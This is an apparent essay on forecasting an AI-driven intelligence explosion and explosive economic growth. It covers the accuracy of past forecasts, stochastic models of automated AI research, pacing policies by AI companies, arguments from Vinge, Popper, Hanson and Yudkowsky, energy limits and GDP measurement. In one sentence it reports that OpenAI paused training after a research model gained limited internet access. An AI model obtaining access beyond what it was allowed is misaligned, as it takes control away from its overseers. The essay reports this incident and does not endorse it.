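Kahn and Wiener expected too much new technology, people on PredictionBook expected too many events, and AI researchers in 2022 apparently expected too little progress, so there is no standard correction for today's forecasts. Moving every date later because past futurists were overconfident would have made recent AI forecasts worse.

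### What carries over to a break

These records come almost entirely from periods when the economy behaved much as it had before, so they show how forecasts lose accuracy as ordinary shocks build up. A break would cause far larger errors. Suppose economists forecast growth of 2% a year and it rises to 30% immediately afterwards. After five years, output will be about 3.4 times what they predicted. In the example with 60 years of data, the typical error over the same period was less than 5%. Years of good results in ordinary times are therefore very weak evidence of how well the same forecasters would do across the threshold.

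After a break, forecasters would also have to start again with little data. Three years later, a ten-year forecast based only on data since the break would typically have almost twice the error of one based on 60 years of data. This assumes that the new trend is stable and its random shocks are no larger than before. If growth were still accelerating, a straight line fitted to those three years would be too low from the start.

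Past accuracy may even be misleading about whom to trust on the events that matter most. When Tetlock and colleagues asked in 1997 about the chance of nuclear war within ten years, specialists said 5% and non-specialists said 13%. There was no nuclear war, so the specialists scored better. If there had been one, they would have scored worse, with 0.85 against the non-specialists' 0.73 (lower is better).

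Suppose one economist gives explosive growth from AI a 1% chance in each decade and another gives it 10%. In every decade without explosive growth, the first economist will get the better score, even if the true chance was 10%. It would take many decades of data to find out who was right. Explosive growth could settle the question sooner, but by then it would be too late to use the answer.

Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for rare disasters, because the Brier score hardly distinguishes between a small chance and a tiny one. Suppose one economist gave explosive growth a 1% chance, another gave it 10%, and it happened. Their Brier scores would be 0.98 and 0.81, while their logarithmic scores would be 4.6 and 2.3, making the first economist's penalty twice the second's. Logarithmic scoring would therefore give forecasters a better reason to take an unlikely break seriously,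 but it wouldn't help them estimate how likely the break was.

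## How precisely the date could be known

Nobody has a track record of dating economic breaks, but theory can show how well anyone could date one under ideal conditions. Suppose the simple model of automated research is right, AI has taken over all AI research, the returns parameter r is 1.39, and software quality is doubling every 4.5 months. The smooth version of the model gives a single date for the singularity, about 16.7 months away. Real research is less regular. A discovery might come next week or next year, and each one changes how quickly the next follows.

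### When improvements arrive at random

Li and colleagues replaced the smooth curve with a series of separate improvements, each raising software quality by the same percentage. The wait for the next improvement is random, but it gets shorter on average as software improves, because better software does more research.

If each improvement doubles software quality, the first takes 4.5 months on average, and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. The infinite series of average waits (4.5, 3.4, 2.6, 2.0 months and so on) adds up to 19.0 months, which is the average time to the singularity. Any single wait could be much shorter or longer than its average, so there is a 5% chance that the singularity comes within 9.7 months and a 5% chance that it takes more than 31.9.

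The range is this wide because a few early waits largely determine the date. The first three make up more than half of the average total wait and about 80% of the variance in the total. Later waits are so short that variation in their length hardly affects the date.

If progress consists of many small improvements, luck averages out and the range of possible dates is narrower. The table compares improvements of different sizes, starting from the same average pace.

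| Each improvement raises software quality by | Average wait (months) | 90% range (months) | Chance of a singularity within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 to 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 to 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 to 31.9 | 14% |
| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 to 57.0 | 20% |

Nobody has measured which row is closest to real AI research, which includes both small engineering gains and occasional breakthroughs. Li and colleagues prove that equal-sized improvements make the date as predictable as possible for a given average wait and starting rate, so a mixture of sizes would widen the range. But they also assume that the chance of an improvement next week doesn't depend on how long researchers have already waited. If companies released improvements on a regular schedule, the date would be easier to predict.

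In this model, randomness affects only the timing of a singularity, which is certain if r is above 1 and impossible otherwise, whatever the size of the improvements.

### Why the date stays uncertain

As the date gets closer, the uncertainty around it shrinks in months but not as a proportion of the time left. After each improvement, the process is the same as it was at the start, except that it runs faster, so the remaining waits and the range around the date all shrink by the same factor. The table shows this for doubling-sized improvements.

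| Current average doubling time | Average time left | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 months | 19 months | 9.7 to 32 months |
| 1 month | 4.2 months | 2.1 to 7.1 months |
| 1 week | 4.2 weeks | 2.1 to 7.1 weeks |

The best forecast would also keep changing, even if the forecaster knew every parameter. If a month passes without an improvement, the expected time left stays the same, so the forecast date moves a month later. When an improvement arrives, the date jumps earlier.

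This makes it hard to prepare on time. Suppose a government needs twelve months to put a safeguard in place and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singularity. Li and colleagues calculate that the government must start while the average doubling time is at least 5.6 months. At 4.5 months, the chance of a singularity within a year is 14%, so it is too late to start. They therefore suggest tying plans to the current doubling time instead of a calendar date.

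### When r is uncertain

So far the forecaster has known r exactly. Li and colleagues also consider a forecaster who has only one of the published estimates of r, with a 90% interval of about 0.7 to 2.1. They turn this interval into a probability distribution and go back to the smooth equation to isolate the effect of r.

In this distribution, r has a 74% chance of being above 1. If it is, the median wait is 17.3 months, but there is a 15% chance that the wait is longer than five years and a 7% chance that it is longer than ten.

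Assuming that r is above 1, the 90% range for the wait runs from about five months to nearly fifteen years. The long waits come from values of r only slightly above 1. When r was known and each improvement was the size of a doubling, the range was 10 to 32 months. Better estimates of r would therefore narrow the range much more than better knowledge of how regularly improvements arrive.

The median of 17.3 months also leaves out the 26% chance that no singularity happens. With that chance included, the probability of a singularity reaches 50% about 27 months after full automation. Quoting only the 17.3-month median therefore makes the singularity seem closer than the forecast implies.

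The average wait is infinite, even when r is certain to be above 1. Beyond a few years, the chance of a longer wait roughly halves each time the wait doubles. A wait of 10 to 20 years is about half as likely as one of 5 to 10 years, but about twice as long, so each of these ranges adds roughly six months to the average. Every further doubling adds about another six months, without limit. Forecasters who are unsure whether r is close to 1 should therefore report medians and ranges, because an average would depend mostly on where they cut off the longest waits.

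### How soon anyone could detect the acceleration

An observer could learn more about r by checking whether improvements were arriving faster and faster. Li and colleagues calculate how many improvements an ideal observer would need to see to choose between two explanations. In one, improvements arrive at a constant average rate, which is steady exponential growth. In the other, the rate rises by a known percentage after each improvement. The observer knows the starting rate and exactly when each improvement arrives, and makes a single decision with at most a 5% chance of error whichever explanation is true.

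| Each improvement raises software quality by | Improvements needed | Average time to observe them | Software quality by then | Average time left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 3.6 times the start | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 17 times | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 512 times | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 100,000 times | 0.3 months |

If each improvement is a doubling, even an ideal observer can be confident that the explosion has begun only after nine doublings. By then, most of the explosion is over, software is improving about eleven times as fast as at the start, and the singularity is probably between 0.9 and 2.8 months away.

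Small improvements give much more warning because they provide more data. The difference from steady growth builds up with each improvement, and the evidence from the wait for each one grows with the square of that difference, so the total evidence grows roughly with the cube of the number of improvements. If each improvement sped up research by only an eighth as much, the observer would need about four times as many, but research would have accelerated only about half as much by the time of the decision.

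Real observers would usually do worse. They don't know the starting rate, and Li and colleagues suggest, without proving it, that this would raise the number of improvements needed by about 60%. With 1% improvements, that would reduce the average time left from 10 months to about 7.5. Real observers also don't know when the acceleration begins, and if they repeat the test after every improvement, they need a stricter standard to avoid false alarms.

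They also don't know how strong the acceleration might be. If r could have any value above 1, no fixed number of improvements would be enough, because very slight acceleration looks almost exactly like steady growth. But with acceleration that slight, the singularity would also be a long way off, so this is less worrying.

Improvements are hard to count, too. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model and grouped into 372 sets of related results. A day later, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. An observer could count 722, 719 or 372 new ideas, and none of these numbers measures how much AI research has sped up. People inside AI companies might still spot an acceleration sooner than the table suggests, because they can use evidence that the economic model leaves out, such as the results of their own experiments.

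Li and colleagues warn that their figures illustrate the mathematics and aren't forecasts of AI development. They assume no shortage of chips or data and a constant r, and they chose the size of an improvement themselves. A calendar date would also have to account for uncertainty about when AI takes over research, because all of these waits begin then.

### What a fixed delay changes

Any fixed delay before improvements start helping with research prevents the singularity, and the equation for Li and colleagues' delayed version shows why. Today's AI researchers run on the software of some months ago, but the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on today's best software. If B stands for software quality raised to the power β, the equation becomes:

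dB/dt = C × (B at the start of the delay)^r

C is a constant. Progress during one delay period depends only on software that already exists, so B is still finite when the period ends. Only a finite number of delay periods fit before any given date, so B is finite at every date.

With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the number of digits in software quality eventually doubles about every 6.4 months. But quality no longer becomes infinite on a particular date, so forecasters would have to choose a finite level, such as research going ten times as fast as today, and estimate when AI would reach it.

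Li and colleagues' proof requires all of the feedback to pass through the delay. If AI could also make some improvements that helped with research immediately, the proof would not apply.

The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that from November 2026 Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, recommended 60 to 90 days as a general rule. In Li and colleagues' model, if the feedback already took three months, a 14-day wait would lengthen the eventual doubling time for the number of digits from 6.4 to 7.3 months, and a 90-day wait would lengthen it to 12.6 months.

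Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a 14-day waiting period far too short. He supposes that self-improvement has to go through six more generations of Anthropic's models, in which case the waiting periods would add only 12 weeks. The rule could therefore have little effect on a forecast, even though it removes the singularity from the equation.

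### Forecasts that change the outcome

The calculations above treat the chances as fixed, but people can change them. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risks of building AI depend heavily on what developers and governments choose to do, and are not fixed like the odds of a dice roll. The date of an intelligence explosion depends on their choices too. Publishing a forecast of that date can change the choices it assumes, so the Lucas critique applies to the forecast itself.

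A forecast that simply extended the trend in AI progress from the summer of 2026 would have left out the reaction to it. In July, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated research might speed up AI progress beyond human control and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of controlling the pace. In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called for slower development, and the first reason it gave was how fast AI had been advancing since about that summer. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours of one another.

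So far the companies have slowed down only a little. Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said that no safety incident had prompted the delay, so the company was fairly clearly acting on what it expected. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It paused because a research model had gained limited internet access. Forecasters could treat such incidents as random shocks and estimate how often they happen. Reactions to forecasts are harder to include, because they depend on what the forecasters publish.

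Forecasts could also speed up AI development. *Pacing the Frontier* describes intense competitive pressure on companies and countries not to slow down alone. A government that expected a rival to automate AI research by 2028 might spend more to automate it first.

In some cases, no single published date could be right. Suppose the explosion would come in 18 months if nobody reacted, but developers would delay it by a year if the published forecast were less than two years. If a forecaster publishes any date less than two years away, developers slow down and the explosion comes after 30 months. If she publishes a date two years away or more, nobody slows down and it comes after 18. She can avoid the problem by publishing both results, 18 months without a slowdown and 30 months with one. If developers reacted more gradually, some published date might come true, but to find it she would have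 to know how strongly they would react.

Policy can matter as much as the uncertainties in the model. The table starts from the smooth equation's 16.7 months and changes only what happens after AI takes over research. All the policies except the six-week stop come from Li and colleagues' extensions of the model.

| Policy | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|
| No slowdown | 16.7 months |
| All AI research stops for six weeks | 18 months |
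| Half of the AI researchers permanently do other work, such as safety research | 44 months |
| The share doing other work rises with software quality, to 47% at ten times today's level and 85% at 1,000 times | Never, but exponential growth continues |
| New software can't help with research for a fixed period | Never, but growth stays faster than exponential |

Suppose a forecaster gives equal odds to no slowdown and to a policy that permanently moves half of AI researchers to other work. The average of the two dates is about 30 months away, which would be wrong by more than a year under either policy. Readers need both dates and the probability of each policy. They also need to know whether the forecaster assumes a slowdown will last, because a temporary pause may barely change the date.

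Forecasts of this kind are harder to score because outsiders may not be able to tell which policy the companies followed. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training begin. There is some evidence that the delay was real, because the company had already disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk. But outsiders still can't measure how much the delay slowed progress.

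If no intelligence explosion has happened by 2030, some people will say the forecasts were wrong and others will say the slowdown worked. A forecaster could make that dispute easier to settle by stating in advance what would count as a slowdown and which public records would confirm it.

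## What could still be forecast beyond the threshold

Two well-known arguments imply that even a forecaster who knew the threshold date could say nothing about the economy after it. One is about minds more intelligent than ours, and the other is about knowledge that nobody has yet.

### The case against any forecast

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, called the arrival of superhuman intelligence a point "where our models must be discarded", and wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. His argument has this form:

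1. Technology will produce minds more intelligent than people.
2. These minds will drive further progress, including the creation of still more intelligent minds.
3. People can't foresee what much more intelligent minds will do.
4. Therefore, people can't foresee what the world will be like afterwards.

Vinge supported the claim about foresight mostly by comparing the change to the rise of humans among the other animals. He also thought science fiction writers had already run into the problem. They had once set civilisations they couldn't understand millions of years in the future, but when they extrapolated carefully, they now reached something unknowable in the near future.

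The argument works better for humanlike minds than for new kinds of mind. Vinge distinguished "weak superhumanity", a mind like a person's that runs much faster, from "strong superhumanity", a mind that thinks in a better way. He doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking, however fast it ran, would produce any human insight. People could probably predict a good deal about a sped-up person, who would still want familiar things, but much less about a new kind of mind.

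Vinge later defended a milder claim. When Finney, Hanson and colleagues debated his idea on an email list (*Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion*, 1998), he replied that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. People might still forecast some effects of progress they understand less well.

The philosopher Karl Popper had reached a similar conclusion without mentioning superhuman minds. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his argument from the preface to *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). Its core is:

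1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict, by rational or scientific methods, how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Therefore, nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper argued that we can't predict the growth of knowledge, because anyone who knew tomorrow's discovery today would already have made it. He also claimed to have a proof that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results. If he was right, this limit would apply to an AI forecaster too.

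Popper's argument matters more when growth is fast. Suppose all growth comes from new ideas. After ten years of 2% growth, 18% of output depends on ideas nobody has today, compared with 93% after ten years of 30% growth.

### What Popper's argument allows

Popper made an exception for much of economics. He accepted that economists could predict certain developments under certain conditions, and ruled out only predicting history to the extent that new knowledge might influence it.

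This exception rests on a distinction, explained in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, between conditional predictions, which have the form "if X happens, Y will happen", and unconditional ones. Astronomers can predict unconditionally that an eclipse will happen on a certain day, because they combine conditional laws with the known positions of the Sun, Earth and Moon. That works because the solar system, unlike any modern society, is isolated and repetitive.

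Popper also separated laws from trends, such as the 2% growth of American incomes. A trend can reverse when the conditions behind it change.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's claim about knowledge is true only by definition. If "future knowledge" means what nobody knows yet, nobody can have it now, but that doesn't show how much of what people will accept in a century is still undiscovered. Even if nobody can know everything important about the future, somebody might know some of it. The article mentions people in the early twentieth century who predicted television without knowing how to build it.

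Economic history is a further reason to doubt that Popper's argument rules out all growth forecasts. Nobody in 1870 could have described antibiotics or the computer, yet American income per person then grew by about 2% a year for nearly 150 years. A forecaster could have predicted that rate without foreseeing any particular invention, because the effects of thousands of discoveries added up to fairly steady growth. With AI, that rate might change, or a few discoveries might matter so much that their effects no longer average out.

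### Predicting the winner without the moves

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who writes about the risks of AI, answers Vinge with an example from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (Read the Sequences), he imagines Garry Kasparov playing a weaker grandmaster. Yudkowsky can't tell from the moves which player is stronger, so his best guess at the next move would be the same whichever of them was playing, but he can still expect Kasparov to win.

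A player's moves must be hard to predict if the player is much better than the observer. As Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* points out, anyone who knew exactly where the chess computer Deep Blue would move could play as well as Deep Blue by copying it. But the stronger the program, the more confidently an observer can predict that it will win. The essay *Vingean uncertainty* concludes that people can still predict some things about minds smarter than their own.

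A commenter on *seq rerun belief in intelligence*, a forum discussion of Yudkowsky's essay, objected that coins behave the same way even though they aren't intelligent. Nobody can predict each toss, but about half of many tosses will be heads. So predictable outcomes don't always come from intelligence, but the source of the unpredictability can still matter. *What is Vingean uncertainty?* describes an opponent who picks at random among moves that look reasonable. Her next move is as hard to guess as a champion's, but there is no reason to expect her to win.

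Chess is an easy case because everyone knows the rules and what each player wants. To predict economic outcomes, forecasters would first need to know what powerful AI systems, or their owners, were trying to achieve. Even then, knowing that two players are both brilliant doesn't help predict which will win, and an economy would have many such players, all pursuing different goals.

Hal Finney, a programmer who took part in the 1998 debate, thought people might be able to predict a few simple things about superhuman minds without understanding them. He drew an analogy with insects. Butterflies have no idea what humans think, but their instinct to avoid large animals usually works on humans too. Lice and cockroaches live successfully among people without knowing anything about cities. The analogy also suggests that such predictions would be limited, since a butterfly's instincts don't warn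 it about insecticide.

### Several meanings of "singularity"

Some of the disagreement is about what people are predicting. Hanson complained in 1998 that many people expected a big, fast change, but few agreed on what it was or why it would happen. Anders Sandberg, then a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, collected nine meanings of "singularity" in a 2010 overview. The table paraphrases five and adds what each would mean for a forecaster.

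| Meaning of "singularity" | What it would mean for forecasts |
|---|---|
| Technology and the economy keep speeding up | Possible, if the acceleration follows a stable curve |
| Intelligent systems improve themselves | Possible, if someone can measure the feedback |
| Nobody can foresee what comes next | Impossible, by definition |
| Growth reaches its fastest point, then slows | May become easier afterwards |
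| Progress becomes infinite at a definite date | The model fails by that date |

Only the third meaning makes forecasting impossible by definition. A future could also be unforeseeable in most ways while economic models kept working. Damien Sullivan, another participant in the 1998 debate, imagined people merging into a shared mind that no novelist could write about, but in which an economist would see "nothing more than a modest increase in GNP" (gross national product, a measure similar to GDP). Conversely, if output grew 30% a year but consisted mostly of familiar goods, ordinary models would fail in a world that people could still picture quite well.

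### Supply, demand and competition

Hanson's reply to Vinge is that superhuman minds would still face scarcity and competition, so economists could work out some consequences without understanding how those minds think. In the 1998 debate, he accepted for the sake of argument that computers might dominate the economy and keep growing at their usual pace. The economy would then double about every two years. Hanson wasn't sure this was fast enough for Vinge's scenario, but it means growth of about 41% a year, well above the explosive rate. His disagreement with Vinge was therefore about whether economists could still work out some consequences, not whether ordinary forecasts would survive.

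Robin Hanson's most detailed attempt to forecast beyond the threshold is *The Age of Em*, a 2016 book about an economy of "ems", human minds copied from brain scans and run as software. Its central result comes from supply and demand. If anyone can copy a good worker cheaply, companies will keep making copies until another one no longer pays for itself, which pushes wages down to roughly the cost of running a copy.

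The same reasoning can be used to estimate what AI workers would earn. In Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, a machine worker costs $15,000. Suppose it lasts five years and uses $1,000 of electricity a year, and investors want a 30% annual return. It then costs $8,500 a year: $4,500 in returns to investors, $3,000 in wear and $1,000 in electricity. If it earns more than that, someone can profit by building another. So a person who does exactly the same work can't earn much more than $8,500 a year for long, even if nobody understands how the machine reasons.

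The conclusion depends on several conditions, and each could fail:

- Machines must be close substitutes for people. In Nordhaus's simulation, where they are only imperfect substitutes, wages eventually grow by 200% a year.
- Companies must be able to build more machines. If chips are scarce, pay for the work stays higher and the owners of chips receive most of the difference.
- Owners must compete. A monopoly or a government could limit the number of copies and keep their price up.

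Hanson's ems are also an easy case for economics. They start as copies of people, so they probably want many of the things people want, and in Vinge's terms they are only weakly superhuman. Vinge expected strongly superhuman minds to copy and merge parts of themselves. If rival AI systems could merge, or make perfectly reliable agreements with one another, economists couldn't assume they would compete in the usual way.

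### How long energy use could grow

Physics limits any economy, whoever or whatever runs it. People use energy at a rate of about 20 trillion watts, and nearly all of it ends up as heat. The Earth radiates about 240 watts per square metre into space. If people add heat, for example from nuclear power, the planet warms until it radiates the extra heat too.

The table shows what happens if energy use grows by 30% a year and all of it adds heat. The warming figures come from the standard law for how much a warm body radiates. They leave out feedbacks such as extra water vapour in the air, which would probably increase the warming, and any warming from greenhouse gases.

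| Years from now | Energy use relative to today | Heat added (watts per square metre) | Direct warming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01°C |
| 10 | 14 | 0.5 | 0.1°C |
| 20 | 190 | 7.5 | 2°C |
| 30 | 2,620 | 103 | 24°C |

After about two decades, the added heat would be roughly twice that from doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. After three, much of the planet would be uninhabitable for people.

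Solar power adds less heat, because most of the sunlight would have warmed the ground anyway. But according to Trammell and Korinek, sunlight reaches the Earth's surface at a little over 5,000 times the rate at which people use energy. If energy use grew by 30% a year, it would match that supply after about 33 years. Even if industry in space captured the Sun's entire output, energy use could grow at that rate for only about 117 years.

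Minerals set similar limits. If the known deposits of a metal would last 250 years at today's rate of mining, they would last less than 17 years if mining grew by 30% a year. Recycling, substitutes and new deposits could extend that, though doubling the deposits would add less than three years.

These limits apply more firmly to energy and materials than to output. If output grew 30% a year while the energy needed per dollar fell by 5% a year, energy use would take 25 years rather than 20 to grow 190-fold. If growth came mostly from better designs and services, output could keep rising after energy use had stopped growing. Economists can therefore set a maximum for energy use without knowing much about AI, but to turn it into a limit on GDP they have to guess how efficient the economy could become.

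A physical limit sets only a maximum, and growth could stop well below it. Ord and *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a report mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, both note that growth towards infinity usually slows long before it gets there. Nobody knows when AI research would begin to slow.

### When GDP stops being informative

A forecast of output is useful only if output still measures something people care about. To compare output between two years, statisticians add up different goods, weighting each by its price. This works well when prices and products change slowly.

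Suppose an economy spends $90 on food and $10 on computing, and the quantity and price of food never change. In an ordinary year, people buy 20% more computing at a price 10% lower. In a year of explosive growth, they buy 100 times as much at one-fiftieth of the price. The table shows how much the economy grows, depending on which prices statisticians use.

| Prices used | Growth in the ordinary year | Growth in the explosive year |
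|---|---|---|
| Last year's | 2.0% | 990% |
| This year's | 1.8% | 22% |
| Geometric average of the two results | 1.9% | 265% |

The choice hardly matters in the ordinary year, but in the explosive year it determines whether growth is far above the 30% threshold or below it, even though every figure uses the same correct data. The United States uses the geometric average. Updating the prices more often would help, but weekly updates would give yet another answer, about 90%, if computing's share of spending rose steadily.

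New products create a different problem, because they have no price from the year before. Suppose a new treatment goes on sale for $1,000 and many patients would have paid $50,000. Most of the benefit comes from the treatment becoming available, but a growth index normally counts price changes only after a product is on sale. If AI led to many such products every year, measured growth would miss a larger share of the improvement.

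Kurzweil's complaint that official figures miss free digital products would also matter more. If a million households each replaced a $2,000-a-year tutor with an equally good free AI service, their spending on tutoring would fall by $2 billion a year. They might spend the money on other things, but GDP still wouldn't include the free lessons.

GDP could remain useful for some purposes long after it stopped measuring living standards. Governments tax income and sales and owe their debts in money, so a budget office would still want to know how much money the economy generated. For that it would need GDP in current prices, which doesn't require comparing goods across years.

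### What economists could measure instead

Ruan (2026), in *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics*, argues that the measurement problem goes beyond missing data. If machines do most work, people can no longer rely on wages for a share of output. An abundant digital service might cost almost nothing yet be immensely useful. AI systems might also influence what people want, which would make purchases weaker evidence of what is good for them.

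Ruan proposes to measure how much an action adds to people's lasting ability to live well, compared with what would have happened without it. Health, relationships, security and control over one's own life would count separately, and so would the distribution of benefits. Gains in one could make up for losses in another only above critical thresholds, so a country could not offset a collapse in health by producing more entertainment. GDP and profit would remain as partial signals.

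A companion framework, Return on Flourishing, compares improvements of this kind with the resources spent on them. But Ruan chose not to write the theory as equations and leaves fitting it to data for later. Forecasters can't yet score a prediction against it, and before they can, people would have to agree on moral questions such as where the thresholds lie.

Ruan's list of what might stay scarce is more immediately useful for forecasting. It includes energy, land, minerals, computing equipment, human attention, care, trusted institutions and positional goods (things that are valuable because other people don't have them, such as a house with the best view). Forecasters could track physical quantities like energy use, computing power and life expectancy without deciding how to combine them into a single figure. A single figure would be more convenient, but units such as the kilowatt-hour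 would still mean the same thing beyond the threshold.

### What forecasters can offer instead of a number

A single estimate becomes much less useful when growth is fast. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective computing power, which combines more chips, better chips and more efficient software, is growing about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would be ten billion times as great in ten years. It would be about ten million times as great if the true rate were fivefold, and about ten trillion times if it were twentyfold. Genewein and colleagues warn that when uncertainty grows this quickly, a mean or median may not help anyone decide what to do.

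One alternative is a conditional forecast. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by three-quarters each year, a task that costs $1 billion today will cost a little under $1,000 in ten years. This result doesn't depend on any further improvement in what the best AI can do. The forecast doesn't include the probability that the condition will hold, though the forecaster could estimate that separately. It may also matter less than it appears to, because more advanced AI might need far more computing power and people might mostly want the advanced kind.

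Scenarios describe several possible futures without choosing one. Vinge used three for planning: no singularity, or none that anyone could recognise; a very fast transition; and a gradual one. They cover nearly every possibility but contain almost no detail. A more detailed scenario is easier to plan for but less likely to happen. If it depends on five independent assumptions, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is about a third.

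Scenarios can also overlap. Genewein and colleagues describe four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence: larger versions of the same systems, new kinds of AI, large groups of AI systems working together, and AI that improves itself. Several could happen at once, so their probabilities need not add up to 100%.

Forecasters can also give bounds, such as limits on energy use. These may be very reliable, but they leave a huge range of possible growth rates. Annual growth of 2% and annual growth of 30% would both stay within the Earth's energy limits for more than twenty years.

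The last alternative is to look for choices that would work acceptably in many futures, instead of trying to predict the future. Suppose a government currently collects 30% of national income through a 45% tax on wages, which make up two thirds of income. A 30% tax on all income would collect the same share, but it would discourage some investment and leave output 3% lower. The table shows what each tax would raise, with today's output set at 100.

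| Future | Tax on wages | Tax on all income |
|---|---|---|
| Output stays at 100 | 30 | 29 |
| Output rises to 122, as it would after ten years of 2% growth | 37 | 35 |
| Output doubles and wages fall to 5% of income | 4.5 | 58 |

The tax on all income raises slightly less in ordinary times but avoids a disaster if wages collapse, when many people would need support. On expected revenue alone, it is the better choice if the chance of such a collapse is above about 2%. The government still needs some idea of the odds, but it doesn't have to decide whether they are 10% or 50%, or know when the collapse would come.

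In exchange, it raises a little less revenue in the futures that most economists expect. The choice is also robust only across the futures included in the analysis. If the owners of AI could move their income abroad, the tax on all income might fail too.

Popper recommended "piecemeal social engineering", in which a government pursues one specific goal at a time, checks for unintended effects and corrects them. This depends less on forecasts than a grand plan does, but it takes time. If a government needs three years to notice and correct a mistake, the economy will have grown by about 6% by then at 2% annual growth, but will have more than doubled at 30%.

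### Which statements would still hold

A statement about the economy is more likely to remain true beyond the threshold if it depends on fewer things staying the same. The examples below are ordered roughly from most to least reliable.

| Statement | What has to stay true |
|---|---|
| Energy use on Earth can't grow 30% a year for fifty years | The laws of physics |
| If wages fall to 5% of income, a tax on wages will raise little | Wages are still a recognisable kind of income |
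| If anyone can copy machine workers, pay for the same work will fall towards the cost of a copy | Companies compete and own what they build |
| World output will be 50 times today's after twenty years of AI-driven growth | The speed of automation is right, nothing stops growth, and GDP still has a clear meaning |
| World output will be 50 times today's in 2050 | All of that, and AI-driven growth starts in 2030 |

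Claims about constraints and conditional claims are therefore more likely to hold beyond the threshold than forecasts of levels or dates. Vinge and Popper were right that much of what people want to know can't be predicted, such as which technologies will exist and what the most capable minds will do with them. They gave much weaker reasons to think nobody could predict how scarce resources would limit those minds, or what would follow if machines became cheap substitutes for workers.

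Some conditional statements might be useful further ahead than ordinary growth forecasts are today. After a few years, those forecasts tend to be little more accurate than a long-run average, whereas the limit on energy use applies whenever growth begins. But such statements can be hard to act on if nobody knows whether their conditions will be met.

Forecasts can also fail if their terms stop having a clear meaning. Output per person, for example, depends on who counts as a person. If an economy contained 10 billion people and 90 billion copied human minds, output per person would be ten times as high if statisticians left the copies out of the population count.
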